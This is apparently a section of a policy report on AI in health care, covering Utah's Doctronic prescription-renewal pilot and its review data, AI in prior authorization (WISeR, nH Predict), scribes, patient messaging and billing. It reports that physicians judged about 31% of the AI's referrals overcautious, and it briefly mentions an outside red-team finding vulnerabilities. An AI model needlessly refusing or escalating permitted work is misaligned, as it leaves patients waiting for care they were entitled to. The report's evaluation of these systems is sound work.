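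A spokesperson for the Utah Department of Commerce presented the urgent care study's result as more than 99% agreement on prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). But the study didn't test renewals. Urgent care patients describe a new complaint, while the danger in a renewal is often something the patient doesn't mention because she doesn't know about it, such as failing kidneys. A system could be very good at assessing new complaints and still miss that danger. The study therefore supports trying the system while its decisions are reviewed, but it is weak evidence for letting the system renew prescriptions on its own.

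### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. They came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare's account gives percentages without the number of cases. For every 1,000 requests that the AI decided, the percentages would work out like this:

| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
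| First physician accepts | 91% of those 720 | 655 |
| First or second physician accepts | 97% of those 720 | 698 |
| Neither accepts | 3% of those 720 | 22 |
| AI passes the request to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician considers this overcautious | 31% of those 280 | 87 |

The 1,000 is only an illustration. If there were actually 200 requests, the 97% would be based on 144 recommendations, and the remaining 3% would be four or five objections.

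The State of Utah's slides for the medical board describe the reviewers' disagreements with the AI as generally mild in risk, and report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This comparison is useful because a system shouldn't have to agree with physicians more often than they agree among themselves. But it can't show who was right, since the AI and the reviewers could all overlook the same blood test.

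The 87 overcautious referrals are a burden on patients and physicians, but a modest one while the system is new. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. This might well help patients, but the new version would be approving cases that the current one refers, and the agreement does not require the count of reviewed cases to restart after such a change. The state should at least require the company to run old requests through the tuned version before using it.

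### What 97% does and doesn't measure

Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with physicians. In the five-month data, the 97% is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two company physicians judged appropriate based on the information the AI had collected.

A second physician reviewed a recommendation only when the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the accepted renewals and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only 86% of the AI's recommendations. The 91% from the first review is the fairer number to compare with another system's agreement rate.

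The physicians also judged the renewals using the same information as the AI. If a patient's potassium was high but their answers didn't reveal it, a physician reading those answers would probably approve the renewal too. Automation bias could also have raised agreement, because the physicians were reviewing decisions the AI had already made. The 97% therefore measures how often physicians agreed with the AI, not how often the AI was right or how patients fared afterward.

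The company also reports no adverse events. It has to tell the state about any it learns of, but the agreement doesn't require it to call patients or check hospital records. Even if every event were reported, zero events in 600 renewals would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.5%. If the company learned of only 1 in 10 events, the rate could be as high as 5%.

### January to September

On October 22, the Salt Lake City radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the data, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns.

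Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is less than 26%, far below the 72% in the earlier data. The two figures probably have different denominators. The 72% may cover only requests that reached a clinical decision, while the 2,317 may include people who failed the identity check, asked for a drug that isn't on the list or gave up halfway. But the approval rate may also have fallen. The difference matters for judging the pilot's benefits, because a patient who doesn't get a renewal has lost time and still has to find a physician.

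We can't calculate a rate from the 13 safety concerns without knowing how many renewals the reviewers checked. The rate would be 2.2% if they checked 600 and 6.5% if they checked 200. The 13 may be the same 3% of recommendations that neither physician accepted, which would mean the reviewers checked about 430. Doctronic's 97% and the 13 concerns would then describe the same result. Nobody has confirmed this, and a safety concern may be more serious than an ordinary request for more information.

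We also don't know whether any of the 13 flagged renewals was a serious error in this report's sense. A reviewer might flag a renewal because of a dangerous drug interaction or because the patient was overdue for a checkup. But 13 is too many to treat the record as clean, so the limits of 1.2% and 0.24% apply to the pilot as a whole only if an expert review finds that none of the 13 was serious.

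The state could settle most of this quickly, and with almost no effort, by publishing Doctronic's monthly counts along with the severity of each disagreement between the AI and a physician. The agreement requires Doctronic to report how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the AI agreed.

### The medical board's objection

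In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on licensing physicians, complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, and called for an immediate suspension. Yet Doctronic had described the pilot in its proposal as a chance for the board to learn, and had promised to share the benchmark results with it. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press, in a story published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that blood thinners, for example, can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed.

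The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one. Hooper Lundy quotes the state as finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care." Officials also invited the board to comment on future proposals, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, and later set up a joint working group with it.

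Physicians reviewed each renewal before it was sent, so the pilot was probably no riskier than many ordinary refill services, which is a good argument against suspending it immediately. That review doesn't address Smith's concern about phase two, when a patient could collect the tablets before a physician looks at the request. Blood thinners are a bad choice for early automation because an error in either direction can do lasting harm. Refusing a renewal is dangerous too, since a patient who stops taking the drug can have a stroke. The state could keep blood thinners at A2 and let other drug groups advance.

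The AMA objected more broadly. Its chief executive, John Whyte, warned of serious risks to patients and physicians if AI works without physicians' input, Axios reported. The AMA has also said that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes." Axios also described critics' fear that people with addictions would manipulate the system, but the pilot excludes controlled substances, which removes most of the reason to try. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published about three months into the pilot, reports that an outside team attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

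### Test results the system may not see

The most important technical objection seems to be that the system may lack the data it needs to escalate cases. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, Jaiswal and colleagues reported finding nothing in the public materials to show that it has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as saying that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

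The agreement supports this reading. It requires the system to ask about blood tests and to check Surescripts for prescriptions, but not to obtain the test results. Asking patients can reveal that a test is missing, but it is a poor way to find an abnormal result. A patient on lisinopril might truthfully answer that she had a potassium test last month without knowing that the result was high. The list also includes spironolactone, which can raise potassium further when taken with lisinopril.

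The Utah Department of Commerce had already defended the state's position in May. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that emergency departments and urgent care clinics often prescribe without a patient's full record, and that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often approves refills from a queue with little individual review of recent laboratory results.

This argument has some force. If clinics do renew lisinopril without looking at potassium results, it would be unfair to require more of Doctronic before allowing it to do the same work. But the memorandum concedes that there is limited precise national data on how thorough these reviews are, and that relying on patients' accounts or Surescripts has led to discrepancies, especially for people who take many drugs. The emergency department is also a weaker comparison than it looks, because a physician there can examine the patient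 and order a blood test.

Utah could compare Doctronic's refills with ordinary ones by having independent clinicians review a random sample from local practices alongside Doctronic's, with full records for both. In the meantime, the simplest fix is to have the system hand back any request for a drug that needs monitoring unless it can read a recent test result, though this would make the service less useful for those drugs. Officials have told the medical board that they are improving the requirements for electronic records and continuity of care, but their slides don't specify whether the system will receive test results.

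### Who answers for a bad renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues also argue that responsibility is unclear. It could fall on the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms capped damages, required individual arbitration and stated that the service created no physician–patient relationship. The agreement also frees the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient.

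According to the office, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and companies must have malpractice insurance or insure themselves and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The officials' slides also list an update to Doctronic's terms to clarify liability. These measures improve the position of an injured patient who wants to sue.

However, the physician named on a prescription is less accountable than they appear. The office says that licensing standards for the clinicians involved are unchanged. Yet in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorized, provided that the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. It would be unfair to punish physicians for decisions they never saw, but the state should say plainly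 that the prescription in these cases names someone whom the licensing division has agreed not to hold responsible.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects more broadly to Utah's approach. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls it a flawed regulatory playbook in its subtitle. Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet rigorous standards like those for physicians, the Associated Press reported. According to the same story, none of the five AI specialists on the pilot's oversight board was a physician. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told The Salt Lake Tribune that independent doctors and pharmacists had helped with the contract. The state has since added an advisory network of clinicians, researchers and policy experts, which reviews new clinical proposals.

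### Independent review and the current phase

The state began an independent review of Doctronic's data in the spring. By late October the review relied on 10 volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor, according to Nonalgorithmic. Volunteers who don't depend on the company are clearly better reviewers than its own physicians, but it's unclear whether they can keep up, especially if they have to review three refill pilots instead of one. The state could pay them. At $150 an hour and two minutes per renewal, a second review of all 600 would cost about $3,000.

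In July, physicians were still reviewing all refills, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 under the new rule. Oskowitz had told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Growth slower than that makes phase one longer, but gives the state more time to fix the gaps before any group advances.

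The agreement's 12-month term ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request another 12 months, but the office says it must decide on any continuation. It has not announced a decision in its published answers. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients on November 19, which suggests that the service has continued in some form. If the agreement ended without an extension, Doctronic had to give the state a final report within 30 days, covering any harm to users and any lawsuits.

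### First prescriptions and other pilots

In October, Utah added three pilots, for prescription refills, pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The state introduced them together with outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's efforts (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

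August AI and Legion Health have refill agreements like Doctronic's. The three pilots' drug lists range from about 20 drugs to about 200. A short list makes it much easier to gather enough evidence on each drug. If all drugs were renewed equally often, 2,000 reviewed renewals would include 100 for each drug on a list of 20, but about 10 for each on a list of 190.

Expect Fitness may assess patients, screen their symptoms and recommend conservative physical therapy exercises. Nolla Health's system does more of a physician's traditional work. It may diagnose acne and choose a treatment, but only for mild cases and only from preapproved topical drugs. A physician must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), so the system is at A2 for now.

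If Nolla's acne system does well under review, it may be a better candidate for A3 than Doctronic's is for blood thinners, provided that the reviewers also count the rashes that turn out not to be acne. The usual harm from a wrong acne cream is irritated skin, which heals when the patient stops using it, while a mistaken renewal of the blood thinner rivaroxaban can kill. The rashes need counting because a first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal in one way: nobody has diagnosed the patient before.

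## Administrative work: prior authorization, records and messages

Software that handles an insurer's paperwork or writes up a visit can harm patients, but it usually gets less scrutiny than software that writes prescriptions because people call its work administrative. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a scan may wait weeks for it or never have it. If a note wrongly records "no allergies," the next clinician may prescribe penicillin to a patient with a life-threatening allergy to it.

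It is more useful to sort these tasks by what an error does and who would notice it:

| Task | Typical error | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a request for coverage | The insurer pays for a needless procedure | The insurer, when it audits claims |
| Refusing a request for coverage | A patient gets needed treatment late or never | The patient and physician, though few appeal |
| Writing a visit note | The note omits a symptom or invents one | Often nobody, until the fact matters |
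| Answering a message | The patient follows wrong advice | Often nobody, because the patient can't tell |
| Booking a visit | An urgent case gets a slot in three weeks | Staff, if the patient gets worse |
| Choosing a billing code | The clinic charges too little | The clinic, which loses money |
| Choosing a billing code | The clinic charges too much | The insurer, if it looks |

An error is most likely to persist when the person it hurts can't see it and the organization running the software loses nothing from it.

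### Why approving and refusing need different authority

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The physician's office sends a request with the diagnosis and part of the patient's medical record. The insurer checks the request against its criteria, such as six weeks of physical therapy before a back scan, and approves it, refuses it or asks for more information. Since January 2026, most public-sector health plans have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, according to Undark (2026).

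For an insurer, approving and refusing should be separate task-action pairs. The insurer has the means and a motive to find wrong approvals because they cost it money, but wrong refusals save it money, so finding them is left to the patient.

Suppose software approves 7,000 requests by itself for treatments that cost about $1,000 each, and 2% of the approvals are mistakes. The insurer loses $140,000. A clinician spending 10 minutes on each request would need nearly 1,170 hours, which would cost about $175,000 at $150 an hour. Automation is slightly cheaper even if the clinician would have caught every mistake, and patients get a faster answer. If the treatments cost $10,000 each, the mistakes would cost $1.4 million, so the software's authority to approve requests needs a price limit. It also needs to exclude treatments that could seriously injure a patient who doesn't need them.

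Only a clinician who has read the record should refuse a request. But if software approves all the easy requests, the clinician sees only the rest and may start to treat each one as a likely refusal. The insurer can counter this by mixing in some unmarked requests that the software would have approved.

### What appeals can't show

The reversal rate on appeal doesn't measure how often an insurer wrongly refuses requests, because it covers only the refusals that patients appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 50 of the refusals, and the insurer overturns 40. The reversal rate is 80%, but the share of all 1,000 refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 4%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 99%, if every one was wrong.

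Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases or more determined physicians than those who don't. Some decisions are reversed because of documents that arrived later, so the original decision may have been reasonable at the time.

Reviewing a random sample of unappealed refusals narrows the range of estimates for how many refusals were wrong. If independent physicians review 100 of the 950 unappealed refusals and find 15 wrong, about 143 of the 950 are probably wrong. Including the 40 overturned on appeal, the estimated error rate is about 18% of all refusals, with a plausible range of 13% to 26%.

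The real figures have the same gap. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional federal insurance for older Americans, refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients or physicians appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so refusals. Insurers could review a few thousand of them cheaply.

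### WISeR: paying vendors from the savings

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year prior-authorization pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, according to Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). CMS justifies the pilot with an estimate that waste makes up 25% of health care spending.

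Private companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that a human clinician must review every refusal. This requirement keeps refusals at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale if the review is more than a formality.

The payment scheme discourages careful review. Vendors earn up to 20% of what Medicare saves on care it doesn't pay for, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). They lose the payment when a patient wins an appeal. A vendor could earn $200 by refusing a $1,000 injection. With the invented appeal figures above, it would lose that money on 40 of every 1,000 refusals, or 4% of its income from them, even if every refusal were wrong. A low score for quality reduces payments by only another 5–10%, according to records that the digital-rights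 group EFF obtained by suing CMS.

Appeals may be even rarer under WISeR because a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). If a physician won't risk going unpaid, no claim is submitted and the patient has no decision to appeal. CMS could remove the reward for refusing requests by paying a fixed fee per review. It already pays its regional claims contractors for the cost of their reviews.

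Most documented failures so far involve delay. Vendors are supposed to answer within three days. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona vendor had sent no letters at all. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Hanson points out that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care, although providers told CMS of patients crying in pain while they waited. Any count of refusals should include requests past their deadline, because a patient still waiting for an answer is no better off than one who has been refused.

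Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Automatic approval is a sensible fallback for elective treatments, as long as the approval reaches the physician. Innovaccer's portal was a month late and still not working on February 5, and in March Ohio providers were complaining of weeks-long waits.

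The number of requests the vendors refused is less certain. EFF counts more than 20,000 refusals by two vendors in the first three months, while Terzo's account of the released records gives 5,944, also for two vendors. EFF also reports that Virtix, the Washington vendor, refused more requests than it approved. Even a correct total wouldn't show how many refusals were wrong, and the records contain little information about how accurate the vendors' AI is.

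Neprash and Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October. They compared the six states with the rest of the country and found 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and about 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The reduction in injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use of services*. Physicians may have learned to meet the requirements, and some patients may have postponed their winter injection until spring.

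Prior authorization probably caused most of the drop. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out served as a control, and their use didn't change significantly. However, the raw figures in Levin-Scherz's *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) show that their use fell 2% in the pilot states and rose 5% elsewhere. If that small difference isn't chance, WISeR's own effect is somewhat smaller than the headline numbers.

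Neprash and Barnett can't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and WISeR's value depends on which it was. Independent physicians could review a random sample of 600 refusals in about 200 hours, at 20 minutes each, for about $30,000. CMS would also need to sample patients with the same diagnoses whose physicians never requested authorization, because a review of refusals would miss them.

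A 2025 planning document lists air ambulance transport, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions to WISeR, according to EFF. CMS should have the results of such a review before it adds anything urgent, though the program may end before CMS can expand it. The Government Accountability Office found in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the vendors, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but the stopgap law that funds the program expires on December 11.

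### The nH Predict lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action over an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient will need.

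The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint, and it has the same flaw as the 80% figure in the earlier example. The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 refusals would go unexamined. The true error rate could be far below 90% and still be unacceptable.

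UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the surviving claims against the company depend on its promise in plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make those decisions. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong.

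Even if a person signed every decision, they may have had little freedom to depart from the algorithm's estimate. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, writes that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of that estimate, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff had more room for exceptions, but they had to offset stays that ran over the estimate with stays that ran under it.

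The court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed, used and oversaw nH Predict, but not the data, rules or source code. The case may therefore show who made the decisions without settling how accurate the algorithm was. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a December 31 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for class certification and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027.

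### State laws that require a human decision

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The law also requires the software to use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data. Many people complain that nH Predict relies solely on group data.

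Texas's SB 815 bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination," as the Texas Medical Association quotes it. Read literally, "partly" could cover software that recommends a refusal for a physician to sign. Software can still approve requests, because the ban applies only to adverse determinations.

Both laws restrict the right thing, but they cover only some patients, because federal law largely governs Medicare Advantage and employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. The judge in the nH Predict case dismissed several state-law claims for that reason.

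They also can't guarantee that a person really makes the decision. Another lawsuit alleges that a system at Cigna let the insurer's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor working at that speed would satisfy a rule that requires only a signature. When Texas audits an insurer's algorithms, it should also check how long each reviewer spent on each refusal and whether the reviewer opened the record.

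### Visit notes

An AI scribe records and transcribes a conversation between a patient and a clinician, then drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. The time it saves varies. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 trial at UCLA, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. Physicians with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's spent about 2% less, a difference that could be due to chance. A smaller 2025 trial at the University of Wisconsin, by Afshar and colleagues, found a larger saving of about half an hour a day and less burnout.

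Neither trial tested notes that nobody checked. Asgari and colleagues (2025) came closer by having clinicians mark errors, sentence by sentence, in a language model's summaries of consultations. In the notes, 1.47% of sentences were invented, and 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were left out. The clinicians rated 44% of the inventions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. For notes of 30 sentences, that is about one major invention in every five notes. These averages include some deliberately varied setups, the best of which had a lower rate of major errors than published rates for notes written by people. Newer models may do better still.

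An error in a note can also spread, because clinicians copy old notes into new ones and other software reads them. If an unsigned note wrongly includes "no history of kidney disease", a renewal tool at A3 may send a prescription based on it.

To justify filing AI-written notes without a clinician's signature, a clinic would need to compare a random sample of them with recordings of the visits, and do the same for notes that clinicians wrote themselves. If each check takes 15 minutes, 600 notes would take 150 hours, or about $22,500 at $150 an hour. If none of the 600 had a major error, the rule of three would put the true rate below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The clinic can't make this comparison if the vendor deletes recordings after a few days, because reviewers can't see from a note alone what it left out.

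The benefit of removing the signature also seems small. The clinician has just seen the patient, so she is unusually well placed to spot an error, and reading a draft takes much less time than writing one. Keeping visit notes at A2 makes sense for now. If a clinic files some narrative text unsigned, it should mark the text as unreviewed and require a clinician to confirm any change to the lists of allergies, medicines and diagnoses.

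### Messages and appointments

Chen and colleagues (2024) had physicians assess GPT-4's draft replies to invented questions from cancer patients. The physicians judged that 7.1% of the drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and 0.6% could cause death. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4, so those rates are out of date, but a busy physician's approval is still weak protection, as the earlier simulation of drafted replies showed.

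A clinic can reduce the risk by limiting what the software may answer. The software can safely use approved wording to answer questions about opening hours or parking. Even a simple-sounding question like "Can I take ibuprofen with my lisinopril?" should go to a clinician, because the combination can damage the kidneys.

A similar division applies to appointments. When an agent confirms or reschedules a checkup, people usually notice its mistakes and can easily correct them. But the agent shouldn't decide which patients can wait. If a patient cancels because she is too breathless to leave the house, the agent has to pass the call to a clinician immediately.

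Predictions of missed appointments are riskier than they seem. Epic's model, for example, did poorly in outside studies. Suppose a clinic double-books 100 patients whom a model gives a 40% chance of missing their visit. If the estimate is right, about 60 of them will come anyway and have to share a slot. Many will have missed earlier visits because they lacked transport or couldn't leave work, so the patients who already struggle to get care will wait longest. A reminder call or an offer of a lift doesn't make patients wait longer when the prediction is wrong.

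### Billing codes that err upward

Clinics and hospitals describe their work to insurers in codes, and a code for a longer visit or a sicker patient usually brings more money. Suppose software codes 10,000 visits and makes 200 errors, half in each direction. Staff look hard for lost income and less hard for excess income:

| | Code too high | Code too low |
|---|---|---|
| Software's errors | 100 | 100 |
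| Errors that staff correct | 10 | 80 |
| Errors left in the bills | 90 | 20 |

The error rate falls from 2% to 1.1%. But the errors used to balance out, and now 70 more bills are too high than too low. If the vendor retrains the software on the staff's corrections, the software gets 80 examples of coding too low and 10 of coding too high, and will probably learn to code higher. Both the imbalance and the effect of retraining can arise without anyone intending them.

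UnitedHealth shareholders allege in a lawsuit that the company shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing (Hughes, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*, 2026). The audit had found $200 million in unsupported diagnoses, according to Potter's *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026). The allegations are unproven and don't concern AI coding, but they show why an organization that gains from errors shouldn't be the only one looking for them.

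An auditor whose pay doesn't depend on revenue should therefore count errors that raise payment separately from those that lower it. If at least 15 of 20 errors raise payment, the software or the corrections are probably biased, because chance alone would produce such a result only about 2% of the time. The auditor also needs to check codes against what happened in the visit. If one vendor's software writes both the note and the code, an invented diagnosis will appear in both, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

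### Rules for each task

The numbers here are starting points that an organization should adjust to its own comparator.

| Task and level | Measure | Audit | Limit | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving coverage, A3 | Cost of wrong approvals | Random 2% of approvals | Written criteria, low-risk treatments under $2,000 | Mistakes cost more than the review time saved |
| Refusing coverage, A2 | Share of all refusals that are wrong | Random refusals, appealed or not | A clinician reads the record, and nobody earns more by refusing | More than 5% are wrong, or requests pass their deadline |
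| Visit notes, A2 | Major omissions and inventions | Random notes against recordings | A clinician confirms allergies, medicines and diagnoses | More major errors than in clinicians' own notes |
| Medical messages, A2 | Serious errors in replies sent | Random replies, plus planted errors | Drafts only | Reviewers miss most planted errors |
| Routine appointments and practical questions, A3 | Wrong bookings, urgent calls not passed on | Random calls and messages | Approved wording, no decisions about urgency | A planted emergency gets through |
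| Billing codes, A2 | Errors in each direction | Random visits, by an independent auditor | No diagnosis that the clinician didn't make | 15 of 20 errors raise payment |

Routine appointments already look suitable for A3, because people notice mistakes quickly and can usually correct them with a phone call. Approvals of cheap, low-risk treatments also look suitable, because the insurer pays for most of its software's mistakes. Simple billing codes could follow if the clinic shares its audit results with the insurers that pay the bills. When any of these systems fails its stop rule, staff should take the work back. The exception is an insurer without enough reviewers, which should approve low-risk requests automatically until it has caught up.
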